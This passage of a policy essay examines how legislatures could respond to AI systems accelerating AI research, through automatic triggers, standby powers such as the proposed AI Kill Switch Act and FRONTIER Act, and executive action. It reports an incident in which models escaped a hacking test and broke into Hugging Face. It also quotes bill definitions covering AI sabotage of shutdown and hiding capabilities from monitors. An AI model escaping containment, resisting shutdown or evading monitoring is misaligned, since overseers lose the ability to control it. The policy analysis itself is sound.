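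They also find that weaker penalties call for a looser limit, and that the government breaks even this looser limit more often. The AI example is similar. With a departure cost of 16 that society also bears, the government breaches the floor of −1.04 about 6% of the time. Lowering the floor to −1.8 cuts breaches to about 3% and the expected loss from 3.30 to 3.07. So a legislature that can impose only a moderate penalty for departure should require less than it would if it could count on obedience.

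When a government breaks a fiscal limit, lenders impose part of the penalty by charging it more to borrow. It is hard to see who would penalise a government for abandoning its restraint on AI. Investors in data centres would probably be pleased, so markets would reward the government.

### Where AI does not fit the models

Real responses to self-acceleration differ in kind, but the models treat the response as a single quantity that can be larger or smaller. There is no agreed scale for comparing the strength of pausing a workload with that of inspecting a laboratory. If a statute required a minimum "strength", a government under pressure could choose whichever qualifying measure slowed the companies least. To prevent this, the legislature would have to set a minimum for each measure it cared about, and it may not know which measure works. Amador and colleagues extend part of their result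 to more general preferences, but both sides must still agree that a higher θ calls for more of the same thing.

They also assume that everyone knows how likely each value of θ is. Central banks can draw on decades of data on inflation and unemployment. There have been no episodes of strong AI self-acceleration from which governments could estimate a variance, and in the quadratic model the choice between a rule and discretion is sensitive to that variance. If *b* is 2, a fixed rule is four times better than discretion when the standard deviation is 1, but more than twice as bad when it is 3.

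The best policy depends even more on how common extreme needs are. Amador and colleagues consider very large needs that are rare but have no upper limit, following a Pareto distribution. Suppose the tempted self gives the future half the weight it deserves. Complete rigidity is then best if the tail exponent, which measures how quickly large needs become rare, is 2 or more, and complete freedom is best if it is less than 2. For AI, the extreme needs are cases in which a very weak response would be right, perhaps because restraint would sacrifice enormous medical or military benefits. Nobody can estimate that exponent today, so any claim that the theory favours a strict AI trigger, or none, rests on an assumed value. A floor with some means of exit is a reasonable hedge, but the theory does not prove that it is best.

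Finally, several of the results assume that the government faces the same problem repeatedly. *Fiscal Rules and Discretion Under Self-Enforcement* (Halac and Yared, 2017) models a government that no outsider can punish, so the rule has to enforce itself. The punishment for overspending is a period of further overspending, which everyone dislikes, before discipline returns. This punishment is credible only if the periods after it still matter, and if AI is rapidly accelerating itself, the period of lax policy might be the only one that matters.

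Athey and colleagues assume that each period is independent of the last, but even if a government had to decide afresh each month, a danger present in March would usually still be there in April. Halac and Yared study fiscal rules with shocks that persist in this way, but their government still faces a new shock in every period. A government with an AI trigger may never face a later round in which a damaged reputation would hurt it, so whatever deters it from abandoning the trigger would have to take effect within the episode, for example through a court order or a public vote.

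## Automatic triggers written into statute

An automatic trigger removes a later government's discretion over whether to respond. Once an official confirms that the indicator has crossed its threshold, anyone who wants to prevent the response has to change the law in public.

*Managing extreme AI risks amid rapid progress* (Bengio, Hinton and colleagues, 2023; final version in *Science*, May 2024) proposes strict requirements that would take effect automatically when AI reached certain capability milestones and relax if progress slowed. The proposal is meant to be politically feasible despite disagreement about how fast AI will advance. A trigger lets legislators vote without first settling that disagreement, since someone who expects slow progress can support it in the belief that it will never operate.

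The proposal does not specify the milestones or who would declare that AI had reached them, and both are hard to settle. Bengio and colleagues point out that tests can sometimes reveal a dangerous capability but cannot reliably rule one out. A system that fails a test may pass it in a slightly different setting or after further training. They therefore want large safety margins, which would mean setting thresholds well below the danger point and accepting more false alarms.

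Relaxing the requirements is also difficult, because a capability milestone stays passed once AI reaches it. A law that relaxes them when progress slows needs a measure of the pace of progress as well as its level. But a restriction that works will slow the pace. If the law then lifts the restriction, progress may speed up and set off the trigger again.

### Germany's emergency brake

In March 2021 Chancellor Angela Merkel and the premiers of Germany's sixteen states agreed that the states would reimpose Covid restrictions wherever infections rose above a set level. When infections rose, several states did not reimpose the restrictions. Parliament then put the agreement into a federal statute, which took effect on 23 April and became known as the emergency brake.

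The indicator was the number of new infections per 100,000 residents over seven days, which the Robert Koch Institute, the federal public health agency, published daily for every district. If a district's figure was above 100 for three days in a row, the state authority announced this, and the restrictions began two days after the third day without any decision by the authority. The law imposed a curfew from 10 p.m. to 5 a.m., limited private meetings and closed many businesses. Above 165, it also stopped most classroom teaching. The restrictions ended after five working days below the threshold, and the scheme expired on 30 June.

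This trigger imposed the restrictions in districts whose leaders did not want them, which the March agreement had failed to do. It is less clear whether the restrictions worked, because vaccination and warmer weather were also reducing infections as the national figure fell from about 169 in late April to about 5 at the end of June.

In November 2021, nearly five months after the measures had expired, Germany's Federal Constitutional Court upheld the curfew, the limits on meetings and the school closures. It accepted that parliament could impose such restrictions directly by statute, with no separate decision by an authority, and that parliament had some latitude to judge the danger while the science was uncertain. The law's short duration and district-by-district design counted in its favour. Because the law applied automatically, residents had no administrative order to challenge in the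 ordinary courts and had to take their complaints to the Constitutional Court. An AI trigger of the same kind could be harder for companies to delay through litigation, at least under German law.

The indicator became outdated before the legal arguments did. By September 2021 vaccination had weakened the link between infections and serious illness, and parliament had made hospital admissions the main indicator for setting Covid restrictions. A threshold of 100 infections would by then have triggered a much stronger response than the danger justified.

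### What an AI trigger could measure

*Training compute*, the number of arithmetic operations used to train a model, is the only obvious candidate for a trigger that already appears in law. *Automated Compliance and the Regulation of AI* lists the main thresholds. The EU AI Act presumes that a general-purpose model has "high impact capabilities" if it was trained with more than 10²⁵ operations, and California's transparency act defines a frontier model as one trained with more than 10²⁶. These thresholds determine which models a law covers but do not trigger any response to self-acceleration.

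Developers measure compute themselves and can estimate it before training begins, so a government could act before then. But they can also stay below a threshold by using computing power when a model answers questions instead of when it trains, as reasoning models do. Compute has no ceiling, but the software improvements Barnett describes make a fixed threshold less effective over time. At the rate Chan and colleagues calculate, a capability that takes 10²⁶ operations today will take 10²⁵ in about 15 months. Self-acceleration consists largely of such software improvements, so compute is a poor way to detect it.

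Legislators have tried to improve on fixed compute thresholds. California's SB 1047, which the governor vetoed, combined its compute threshold with a training cost of more than $100 million, and some newer proposals look at a company's total spending on AI. A 2025 bill by Senator Josh Hawley would let the responsible secretary propose a new definition by rule to replace its threshold of 10²⁶ operations. Better definitions would cover more of the relevant companies, but they still wouldn't measure how much of the research AI is doing.

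METR's *time horizon* comes closer. It is how long a skilled person would need for the tasks that a model completes half the time. An outside organisation measures it, which is an advantage, but METR said in May 2026 that values above 16 hours were unreliable with its existing tasks. It could say only that an early version of Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview had a horizon of at least 16 hours, so nobody could have certified that the model had passed a statutory threshold of 40 hours. A company could also lower its model's score by giving evaluators a version without the tools or extra training that its own researchers use.

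A third candidate is the share of research that AI systems lead. Anthropic reported in September 2026 that Claude led 26% of its AI R&D in August, up from less than 1% in February. A legislature that had chosen 25% in February as a distant warning sign would have had about six months before the share passed it. But Anthropic decides what counts as leading and used its own models to make the ratings. If the figure triggered a pause, a company could assign a person to approve each step and describe the work as led by people. Even a share of 100% would not prove that progress was self-amplifying, for the reason Cunningham and colleagues give.

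A law could instead use the *measured speed-up* of research, which is closest to the definition of AI self-acceleration and has no ceiling in principle. It is also the hardest to measure, because someone has to estimate how fast research would have gone without AI. METR put Anthropic's speed-up at about two, so if a statute set its threshold there, a certifier who relied on the central estimate would be close to a coin toss. A legislature could require the whole range of estimates to lie above two, which would delay the response, or only the top of it, which would bring more false alarms. It would have to choose between them in the statute, or the certifier would in effect decide whether to respond. (American constitutional law may also restrict how far a private body such as METR can do the certifying.)

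The data on both research share and research speed-up come from the companies that the trigger would bind, as METR's did. The Self-Improving AI Monitoring Act, which the Office of Rep. Whitesides has outlined, would direct the federal Center for AI Standards and Innovation to monitor how far AI systems develop their successors. Federal evaluators could request a company's own figures, including its estimates of how much work goes ahead without human review and how it made those estimates. That would tell the government more than it knows now. But companies report such figures today without facing a pause if the figures are high, and a trigger would give them a reason to change how they count.

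### Banks that looked healthy

American bank regulation has relied on companies' own figures for its triggers for more than thirty years. In the 1980s regulators let insolvent savings institutions stay open in the hope that they would recover, and the cost to taxpayers eventually passed $100 billion. Congress responded in 1991 with *prompt corrective action*, which requires regulators to impose tighter restrictions as a bank's capital falls. Capital is the cushion of the owners' money that absorbs losses before depositors or the insurance fund have to. The law uses several measures of it, of which the simplest compares capital with assets:

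| Capital as a share of assets | Category | What follows |
|---|---|---|
| 5% or more | Well capitalised | No restriction |
| 4% to 5% | Adequately capitalised | Limits on taking deposits through brokers |
| Below 4% | Undercapitalised | A plan to restore capital; limits on growth and dividends |
| Below 3% | Significantly undercapitalised | Stronger measures, such as a forced sale of shares or new management |
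| 2% or less | Critically undercapitalised | Receivership or conservatorship, normally within 90 days |

The law leaves regulators some choice among measures, and they can delay closing a bank if they document why another course would be better. But the restrictions are automatic enough that banks want to avoid a lower category. In 2008 IndyMac, a large California lender, was about to drop out of the top category. The Treasury's inspector general found that a senior regulator had let it count $18 million received in May towards its capital for the end of March. IndyMac stayed "well capitalised" on paper, and failed in July. The statute set a precise threshold and specified the penalties, but an official avoided applying them by letting the bank backdate capital.

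The measure also reacts late, because a bank's reported capital falls only after the bank recognises its losses. The US Government Accountability Office concluded in 2011 that prompt corrective action had not prevented widespread losses to the deposit insurance fund during the financial crisis.

The indicator failed even more clearly at Silicon Valley Bank. At the end of 2022 the bank had about $15 billion of unrealised losses on bonds it planned to hold to maturity, nearly as much as its equity, but the rules did not require it to deduct those losses from its capital. It was still in the top capital category when depositors withdrew $42 billion on 9 March 2023, and regulators closed it the next day. The trigger failed without anyone falsifying anything, because it relied on a quarterly measure that left out these losses.

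An AI trigger based on a study as long as METR's would have the same weakness. In Chan and colleagues' scenario, the pace of progress would rise by about 40% during the study if it grew by the same percentage each week. That increase is dangerous unless the threshold leaves room for it.

Prompt corrective action is still the most encouraging precedent for relying on company data. Accounting standards specify how a bank must calculate its capital, auditors check the result, and examiners can inspect the books and order corrections. No comparable standards exist for measuring the share of research led by AI, and developing them would probably take longer than drafting the trigger.

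### A stock market trigger that lasted four days

At the start of 2016 China introduced a *circuit breaker* for its stock markets. A move of 5% in the CSI 300 index of large companies stopped trading for 15 minutes, and a move of 7% closed the markets for the day. The rule came from the exchanges rather than a statute, but it was fully automatic. On 4 January, the first trading day under the rule, the index fell 5% shortly after 1 p.m. and was down 7% within ten minutes of trading resuming. On 7 January the markets closed for the day less than half an hour after opening. The regulator suspended the rule that evening.

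Nobody disputed the index or its calculation, but investors' knowledge of the thresholds created a problem. When prices came close to one, anyone who feared being unable to sell later had a reason to sell at once, which pushed prices towards it. The Chinese regulator acknowledged this "magnet effect" when it suspended the rule. The thresholds were also only two percentage points apart, and falls of 5% had been fairly common the previous summer. The American circuit breaker halts trading when the market falls 7%, again at 13%, and for the rest of the day at 20%. It operated on four days in March 2020. Trading resumed each time, the fall never reached the second threshold, and the rule is still in force.

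AI developers would see a threshold coming too. If a pause would stop new training runs once AI led half of all research, a company at 45% would have a reason to start its largest run immediately and give its AI systems as much computing power as it could find. The law would then speed up research just before the pause. A legislature could reduce this incentive by applying the pause to runs already under way, or by basing each company's permitted computing power on its use some months earlier. Neither would remove the incentive completely, since a company could still use the remaining time to make discoveries it would keep after the pause began.

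### Bans that lift when the regulator is ready

Some members of Congress would avoid the problem of detecting self-acceleration by imposing restrictions at once and lifting them later. The Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act, by Senator Bernie Sanders and Representative Greg Casar, would impose a pause until a new federal department was ready. The Standard reports that the House version covers systems trained with at least 10²⁵ operations. During the pause, companies could not train, modify or fine-tune these systems, or deploy any they had not yet released. Afterwards, according to Tom's Guide's *A new bill could ban powerful AI in the US*, they would need authorisation to develop advanced models and approval to deploy them.

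The new department's secretary would adjust the compute threshold once a year. At the rate of software improvement in Chan and colleagues' calculation, developers would need only about a sixth as much compute for the same capability a year after each adjustment. This drop matters less during a general pause than it would for a trigger, but it could matter a great deal if some developers kept working below the threshold.

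The end of the pause would not depend on AI progress. That protects against a government that ignores a warning sign, because doing nothing keeps the restriction in place. But an administration that opposed AI could prolong the pause by leaving posts in the department empty, while one that favoured the industry could appoint staff quickly and adopt weak rules. Sanders' earlier bill for a moratorium on new data centres, the *Artificial Intelligence Data Center Moratorium Act* (U.S. Senate, 2026), would let Congress decide when to end the moratorium. According to the bill's title, it would last "until legislation is enacted" to protect the public from the dangers of AI. Opponents of AI could then keep it in force merely by blocking later bills.

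The permanent part of Sanders and Casar's *The Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act* depends on capability. The bill defines superintelligence to include any system that matches or exceeds human cognitive performance across a broad range of tasks, or that someone could easily modify to do so. Roll Call's *AI ‘superintelligence’ ban proposed by Casar, Sanders* (2026) adds that the ban extends to systems with "precursor characteristics", including the ability to deceive people or to modify their own functions. These definitions are closer to what the sponsors fear than a compute threshold is, but someone would still have to decide how broad the range of tasks must be. Companies would want to know this beforehand, because the penalties include up to 20 years in prison.

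Representative Ro Khanna's planned Human Control Over AI Act targets self-acceleration more directly. *Ro Khanna plans a bill to ban self-improving AI, CNBC reports* (Stan, 2026) describes a ban on models that recursively improve themselves, or that change their own objectives or shutdown controls without human involvement. The ban would last until federal safeguards existed and a new agency approved the activity. The bill would have to distinguish a model that improves itself from one that writes much of its successor's code while people choose the goals. A broad definition might prohibit the way AI companies already work, but a narrow one might allow nearly full automation as long as a person approved each new version.

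Neither proposal was law in early December 2026. The Sanders-Casar bill was still in committee in both chambers and would lapse when that Congress ended in January. Sanders intends to revive it in the next one, according to TechRadar's *Bernie Sanders claims AI is an 'unprecedented threat' and 'national emergency'*. Khanna had announced his bill in late September but appears not to have introduced it.

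In September, Boston 25 News reported that the Sanders-Casar bill was unlikely to pass a Congress under Republican control. The midterm elections improved its chances. Lau and colleagues report that Democrats will have majorities of at least 259 to 173 in the House and 56 to 44 in the Senate from January. But President Trump has said that the companies will be "policing each other", according to Common Dreams' *Citing 'Civilizational Extinction Risk,' Khanna to Intro Bill to Ban Recursive AI*. If he vetoed a ban, overriding the veto would take two-thirds of each chamber, or 290 representatives and 67 senators if everyone votes. A ban would therefore need substantial Republican support even in the unlikely event that every Democrat voted for it.

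Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, offered legislators a milder alternative in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (2026). Under his proposal, as described in Mynavi News' *Anthropic、次期AIモデルの事前学習を6週間以上延期 CEOが規制の5原則を提唱* (2026), a company with a much more capable new model would have to wait 60 to 90 days before using it to improve the next generation, and an agency could extend the wait. The arrival of such a model would trigger the wait, so nobody would have to estimate how much AI had sped up research. Even if training took no time, a 90-day wait would allow only about four such generations a year, and a 60-day wait about six.

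Anthropic is testing a 14-day wait, which would allow 26 much more capable models a year and do little to slow a company whose training runs take three months. The law would also have to define "much more capable" cumulatively, by comparison with the last model that completed its wait. Otherwise, a company could avoid waiting by making many small improvements. Casar replied that merely slowing development was not enough and renewed his call for a ban, according to Common Dreams' *As Anthropic CEO Calls for AI Slowdown, Experts and Lawmakers Warn* (2026).

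### Rules that start when compliance is cheap

*Automated Compliance and the Regulation of AI* proposes an *automatability trigger*, which responds to falling compliance costs rather than rising danger. A legislature could pass a safety law now that takes effect only once AI has made compliance cheap. The two authors generally disagree about how strictly to regulate AI, but both expect AI systems to do much of the compliance work, such as testing models and writing reports.

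One proposed example is a law against exporting, without authorisation, the weights of models that would help an untrained person engineer a pathogen. (A model's weights are the numbers it learns in training, and anyone who has them can run it.) Determining whether a model falls under such a law currently takes human experts, whom a small company may be unable to afford. The law would take effect one month after the Secretary of Commerce found that an automated system could make this determination with no more than 1% false positives and 1% false negatives. The system would also have to be available to every company covered, for no more than $10,000 per model, and produce a summary that people could review. All these figures are placeholders.

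The accuracy requirement is hard to meet. To be 95% confident that the system missed no more than 1% of dangerous models, the secretary would need to see it correctly identify about 300 different dangerous models in a row, and there may not be that many to test it on. Also, if only ten in every thousand models were dangerous, about half of those the system flagged would be harmless. The secretary would probably have to settle for weaker evidence, which the sample clause permits by leaving the determination to the secretary's "reasonable discretion". This discretion makes the arrangement close to a standby authority.

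The trigger would directly limit each company's compliance costs, whereas a compute threshold limits them only indirectly, by exempting smaller developers. The authors also expect it to create a market for compliance tools, since toolmakers would know they would have customers. But the companies best able to build such a tool may be those the law would regulate, and they could delay the law by not building it. A government that wanted the law to take effect would have to pay for the tool or find an independent developer.

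An acknowledged risk is that dangerous capabilities might arrive before compliance becomes cheap, in which case the law would start too late. Self-acceleration makes the timing particularly uncertain. AI systems that can test other models reliably might also be able to do much of AI research, so compliance could become cheap at about the time the research began to accelerate. If compliance became cheap a few months after that, the law would impose no obligations on companies during those months.

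An automatability trigger also makes no difference to requirements that consist of waiting. The paper's example is a six-month period in which companies may not distribute the weights of their most advanced models. AI can reduce the cost of testing a model during those six months, but it cannot shorten them. The same is true of Amodei's 60 to 90 days, so a legislature that wanted a waiting period would gain nothing by postponing it until compliance was cheap.

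## Standby powers that an official must activate

A legislature that distrusts every available indicator can give an official standby authority instead. The official can weigh evidence that nobody thought to list in the statute, but can also decide not to act.

A standby power works in five steps. The legislature *grants* the power, naming who holds it, which companies it covers and what it permits. To use it, the official makes a *finding*, a formal statement that the conditions in the statute exist, and then issues an *order* to particular companies. The companies can ask the official or a court for *review*. The order *expires* unless the official renews it or the legislature set no end date. For AI self-acceleration, the finding matters most because it determines whether faster research counts as a reason to act.

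### The AI Kill Switch Act

In July 2026 OpenAI disclosed that two of its models, one of them unreleased, had escaped an internal test of their hacking skills and broken into the systems of Hugging Face, a platform where developers share AI models. Two days later Representatives Ted Lieu and Nathaniel Moran introduced the *AI Kill Switch Act* (U.S. House of Representatives, 2026). The draft on Lieu's website has a time stamp of 13 July, eight days before OpenAI's disclosure, though Reason's *'AI Kill Switch Act' Won't Stop Rogue AI* (2026) reports concerns that the bill is a knee-jerk reaction to a single incident.

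The bill covers an AI system if its development used computing power worth more than $100 million at US cloud prices, and if the company offers the system to others and earned at least $500 million from it in the previous calendar year. The Secretary of Homeland Security would have 90 days after enactment to issue rules requiring these companies to maintain the technical ability to stop a system, cut off its users and shut it down.

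Before issuing an emergency order, the secretary must consult the commerce secretary and the Director of National Intelligence and determine that a "covered incident" has occurred. There are four kinds:

- A system sabotages or interferes with a lawful instruction to shut it down.
- Conduct that the developer or operator did not intend causes at least ten deaths or $100 million in economic damage.
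- A system hides a capability, intention or action from a monitoring or shutdown mechanism.
- A system pursues a goal that its developer or operator did not intend, which the bill calls a "loss-of-control scenario".

Only the second kind requires a minimum level of harm. A coding agent that deletes a customer's files against instructions has arguably pursued an unintended goal, so a fairly minor mishap could permit an order. The main protection against an excessive order is the duty of proportionality, which requires the order to fit the "nature and immediacy" of the incident. The secretary could suspend a single account or shut down the whole system.

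Incidents during red-teaming (deliberate attempts to find a system's flaws) or other structured testing do not count. Anadolu Agency therefore concluded that the Hugging Face breach might not have activated the power, even though the breach directly prompted the bill. The government could argue that this exclusion does not apply, because the bill defines red-teaming as testing in a controlled environment and the models had left theirs. But the bill might still not apply to one of the models, because it covers systems that companies offer to others and, as Broadband Breakfast points out, that model was unreleased.

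A company has 48 hours to ask the secretary to reconsider an order, and must obey it in the meantime. The secretary then has five days to answer, and silence counts as a refusal. The company can also challenge the order in the federal appeals court in Washington within 60 days. The bill sets no expiry date for an order. A company that defies one could face penalties of up to $20 million a day, about 15% of daily revenue for a company with annual revenue of $50 billion. The attorney general could also ask a court to enforce the order.

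Acceleration alone would not satisfy these conditions. A company that deliberately hands its research to AI systems is pursuing its own goal, so no loss of control has occurred, however fast the research goes. The company may also be using a model that it keeps internal. The secretary would have to update the definitions of covered companies and systems every year, which could bring internal models within the law. But the bill does not let the secretary change the definition of an incident, so only Congress could add acceleration to the list.

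### The FRONTIER Act

Representatives Jay Obernolte and Lori Trahan introduced the *FRONTIER Act* (U.S. House of Representatives, 2026) on the same day as the Kill Switch Act. It would let the Secretary of Commerce suspend or restrict the "development, deployment, or internal use" of a model trained with more than 10²⁶ operations if the secretary finds that it presents an "imminent catastrophic risk". The secretary could act before anything had gone wrong, even if the company had not released the model or earned anything from it.

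A catastrophic risk is a foreseeable and material risk that a model will contribute to a single incident that kills or seriously injures more than 50 people, or causes more than $1 billion in property damage. The model must do so by helping someone make or release a weapon, by committing a cyberattack or serious crime without meaningful human oversight, or by evading control. The bill defines an imminent catastrophic risk as one that is "present or impending". Read literally, this covers a material risk that exists today even if the disaster may be a year away. A court could instead apply the ordinary meaning of "imminent", which would make the power much narrower.

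So a finding that AI had tripled the pace of a company's research would not be enough. The secretary would have to connect the acceleration to one of the listed kinds of disaster, perhaps by arguing that models now did most of the research with so little supervision that one could escape control. The definition does not cover other concerns about self-acceleration, such as that it could leave governments too little time to respond or give one company enormous power.

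The available response suits self-acceleration better than the required finding does. An order can restrict a model's use for particular purposes, so the secretary could forbid a company to use a model for AI research while letting customers keep using it. That would be easier to defend in public than shutting down a service that hospitals and businesses rely on. The order would automatically extend to later models trained in substantial part on the restricted model's outputs or weights, but not clearly to a successor whose training code the restricted model had written, because the successor is not trained on that code.

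The secretary can first issue a provisional order, which requires only a preliminary determination and lasts at most 45 days. The company has ten days to request a hearing. The secretary then has 30 days to hold the hearing and decide, and must show that adequate evidence supports the order. A final order requires a full written finding and lasts 90 days. Each renewal requires a new finding based on the facts at that time.

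This timetable could leave the secretary too little time to issue a final order. The secretary can issue one only while the provisional order is in force, and cannot issue a second provisional order without materially different facts. If the company requests its hearing on the tenth day and the secretary takes the full 30 days to decide, only five days remain to issue the final order.

The largest developers would have to hire licensed outside verifiers. According to the Office of Rep. Lori Trahan's *Section-by-Section Summary* (2026), a verifier who concludes that a model poses an imminent catastrophic risk must refer it to the secretary within 72 hours. The secretary could still decline to act, and a refusal could go unnoticed because the reports to Congress on the emergency power need only cover the orders issued.

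The bill would also make this procedure the only way for any federal official, including the president, to restrict a frontier model because of imminent catastrophic risk. If Congress passed both bills as drafted, that clause could block some shutdown orders under the Kill Switch Act. The clause would not stop a president who gave a different reason, such as trade or foreign policy.

### The European Commission's powers

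The European Union has a standby authority in force. Under its AI Act of 2024, the European Commission supervises general-purpose AI models, and since August 2026 it has been able to enforce its decisions with fines. It can demand documents and evaluate a model itself. If the evaluation raises "serious and substantiated concern of a systemic risk", the Commission can require the provider to reduce the risk. It can also restrict a model's sale in the EU or have the model withdrawn. A provider that refuses faces a fine of up to 3% of its worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. A panel of independent scientists can alert the Commission to a risk, but the Commission decides whether to act.

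The AI Act defines systemic risk broadly, as the risk of large effects on the EU market, public safety or society as a whole. Its preamble lists "training other models" among the risks that deserve attention. The Commission could therefore more easily than either American secretary make a finding based mainly on acceleration, without an incident. But the Act's strongest measures concern the market, and it generally exempts research and development on a model before its release. The Commission therefore has little power over a company that uses an unreleased model to speed up research in California.

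| | AI Kill Switch Act | FRONTIER Act | EU AI Act |
|---|---|---|---|
| Who activates it | Secretary of Homeland Security | Secretary of Commerce | European Commission |
| Is an incident needed? | Yes | No | No |
| Is acceleration alone enough? | No | No, it must create a risk of a listed disaster | Arguably |
| Does it reach research with unreleased models? | No, unless the secretary widens the definitions | Yes | Mostly not |
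| When an order ends | No fixed date | After 45 days, then 90, renewable | No fixed date |
| Status in early December 2026 | In a House committee | In House committees, under revision | In force |

Both American bills will lapse on 3 January 2027 unless Congress passes them first. Lieu, the fourth-ranking House Democrat, wants a vote on his before then. Lau and colleagues report that Obernolte has not signed on to Trahan's changes to the FRONTIER Act. Trahan published a summary of the changes in November, but not the bill's text. Her planned audits of self-improving AI would give the secretary better information, but would not by themselves make acceleration a ground for an order.

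### Reasons to leave a power unused

Waiting is usually safer for an official's career than activating a standby power, at least until the first serious incident. An official who activates the power is responsible for visible losses, such as customers without a service and falling share prices. If the order prevents a disaster, nobody can prove that one would have happened. If the official waits and a disaster follows, the official shares the blame with the company and everyone else who missed the signs.

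The president can also dismiss the secretaries in the two American bills. In September 2026 President Trump called the claim that AI will take over and destroy the world a "hoax", according to WLRN's *With doomsday AI scenarios floated, what regulations are lawmakers pushing?*. A secretary who signed a finding of imminent catastrophic risk would be contradicting him. Unless Trump changed his mind, the secretary would probably either not issue an order or be replaced.

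Some bills also let officials avoid a decision by doing nothing. Representative Josh Gottheimer's American AI Security Act would require developers to submit powerful models to the National Security Agency before release. MeriTalk's *Gottheimer Pushes Mandatory AI Reviews, CISA Resources* reports that a developer could release its model if the government missed its 30-day deadline, which could be extended by another 30 days. An agency without enough staff to finish its reviews in time would then approve models by default.

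The Credit Control Act of 1969 let the president authorise the Federal Reserve to regulate any kind of lending if he thought this necessary to control inflation caused by excessive credit. The power went unused for more than ten years, and neither President Nixon nor President Ford invoked it even though consumer prices rose about 12% in 1974. This may have been good judgement, since they had reason to doubt that credit controls would help.

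President Carter finally activated the Act in March 1980, with inflation near 15% and an election eight months away. The Federal Reserve had its own doubts and designed fairly mild controls. One required lenders to deposit 15% of any increase in certain consumer loans at the Federal Reserve, without interest. But people reacted far more strongly than officials expected, and some cut up their credit cards and mailed them to the White House. Output fell at an annual rate of about 8% in the second quarter, though a recession had already begun in January. The Federal Reserve removed the controls in July, and the Act lapsed in 1982.

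The power had been in law for a decade, but the government had learned almost nothing about how to use it. A standby power over AI could fail in the same way if officials had not worked out how to check compliance before issuing their first order to restrict internal research. Regular exercises with the companies would help, and officials could hold them without declaring an emergency.

### Powers that are too easy to reach for

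The Economic Stabilization Act of 1970 let the president freeze prices, wages and rents. Nixon opposed such controls and said he did not intend to use them. The Democrats who controlled Congress gave him the power anyway, partly so they could blame him for inflation if he did not use it. On 15 August 1971, exactly a year after signing the Act, he froze prices and wages for 90 days. He also stopped exchanging foreign governments' dollars for gold, which was likely to raise import prices.

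The freeze was popular, and Nixon won re-election in 1972. Some controls lasted until April 1974, when inflation was much higher than at the start of the freeze, partly because of oil and food prices. Nixon used the power for its stated purpose, but the dollar and the coming election strongly influenced when he used it. The Act required no finding about inflation before a freeze, so he did not have to show that conditions had changed since he rejected the idea.

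Congress tried to control emergency powers with the National Emergencies Act of 1976. An emergency now ends after a year unless the president renews it, and Congress is supposed to consider every six months whether to end it. But presidents routinely renew emergencies, and neither chamber voted on ending one until 2019. By the end of 2025, presidents had declared about 90 emergencies under the Act, and nearly 50 were still in force. The oldest was declared in November 1979, when militants held American hostages in Tehran, and it remained in force even though the hostages were released in January 1981.

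These numbers make the record look somewhat worse than it is. Most long-running emergencies support sanctions on foreign governments or groups, which by law can continue only under a declared emergency. But presidents have also used the Act to get around Congress. In February 2019, Congress provided $1.375 billion for barriers on the Mexican border and refused the $5.7 billion Trump wanted. He then declared an emergency to use military construction money. Both chambers voted twice that year to end the emergency, but he vetoed both resolutions and Congress could not override him.

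Courts can stop the misuse of a standby power, but slowly. In April 2025 Trump declared an emergency over trade deficits and imposed tariffs on most of the world under a 1977 law. The Supreme Court ruled in February 2026, more than ten months later, that the law did not authorise them. If AI software improved at the accelerating pace that Chan and colleagues calculate, its quality would double about three times in that period.

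Adam Thierer of the R Street Institute, a free-market think tank, told Reason that the kill-switch power is "far more likely to be used in the wrong ways" than to stop an emergency. He did not point to a particular abuse, but the FRONTIER Act would allow one. Until a final order followed, courts could review a provisional order only on constitutional grounds. A secretary who wanted to help a favoured company could therefore stop its rival's research for up to 45 days on a preliminary determination. If software quality doubles every 4.5 months, the favoured company's software would improve by about a quarter in that time. The secretary could not repeat the order on the same facts, which limits the damage, but one such delay might be enough to decide a close race.

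Requiring stronger evidence and earlier court review makes these powers harder to abuse, but it also gives a reluctant official more reasons to wait. The FRONTIER Act's short provisional order is a reasonable compromise, because it lets the secretary act on weak evidence for a limited time. To renew the order, the secretary must make a new finding that a court can review, which is a stricter rule than the one in the National Emergencies Act. The Kill Switch Act has neither a short initial order nor a renewal rule, so an order could outlast the incident that justified it.

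### A faster government, but no more willing

In statements published by the Office of Rep. Ted Lieu, supporters of the Kill Switch Act praise it for dealing with the problem "before a crisis forces the question", which is the main advantage of a standby power. An order under the FRONTIER Act would take effect as soon as the company received it.

The value of a standby power depends on whether the government wants to act. In the earlier invented example, slowing AI R&D cost 60 if developers had expected it and avoided harm of 100. Suppose that legislating took eight months and 55 of that harm happened in the meantime, leaving only 45 to avoid. Even a government that had been eager to act would then give up, whereas a standby power would have let it act in time. But if developers had expected no restraint, the power would make no difference, because slowing down would cost 130, more than the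 harm it could avoid.

The power can also affect what developers expect, but only if they thought Congress would be too slow to order a slowdown. Those developers now have a reason to prepare for one. The power gives no such reason to developers who thought the president would never order a slowdown, because he can still refuse. A standby power therefore commits the government to very little, since it cannot guarantee even the minimum response that an automatic trigger could require.

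The Kill Switch Act's other half, the duty to maintain a working shutdown mechanism, is a firmer commitment because it would apply whether or not anyone declared an incident. It would also preserve the means of restraint for a later government more willing to use them. Thierer worries that companies would meet the government's standard and do no more. Even this duty would depend on the Secretary of Homeland Security first writing the rules.

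## Leaving the response to the executive

Congress could also pass no law on AI self-acceleration and leave the president to respond with powers it granted for other purposes. The government would then have made developers no promise about its response, which is a weakness if they need to expect restraint beforehand, but executive discretion also has advantages over any law written in advance.

### Speed, secrets and bargaining

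On 12 June 2026, the US Commerce Department ordered Anthropic to suspend access to its most advanced models, Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5, and required a licence for any foreign person to use them, according to News Anyway's *Anthropic Fable 5 Export Controls Lifted After White House Talks* (2026). The department feared that users could get round the models' safeguards. NDTV Profit's *US Lifts Export Controls On Anthropic's Claude Fable 5 And Mythos 5* (2026) reports that Anthropic disputed how serious the flaw was but complied, and both models went offline worldwide. The department lifted the controls on 30 June. Congress could hardly have acted that fast, and it would have struggled to correct a mistake within three weeks.

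A president may also have information that can't be written into a statute. Slowing American research would be much riskier if a rival state were weeks behind than if it were years behind, and the best evidence of how far behind it is would probably be secret. The government may not have much of this evidence yet. Fist and colleagues think policymakers are poorly equipped to measure or forecast the pace of automated AI R&D, and they want intelligence agencies to collect more information on AI development abroad.

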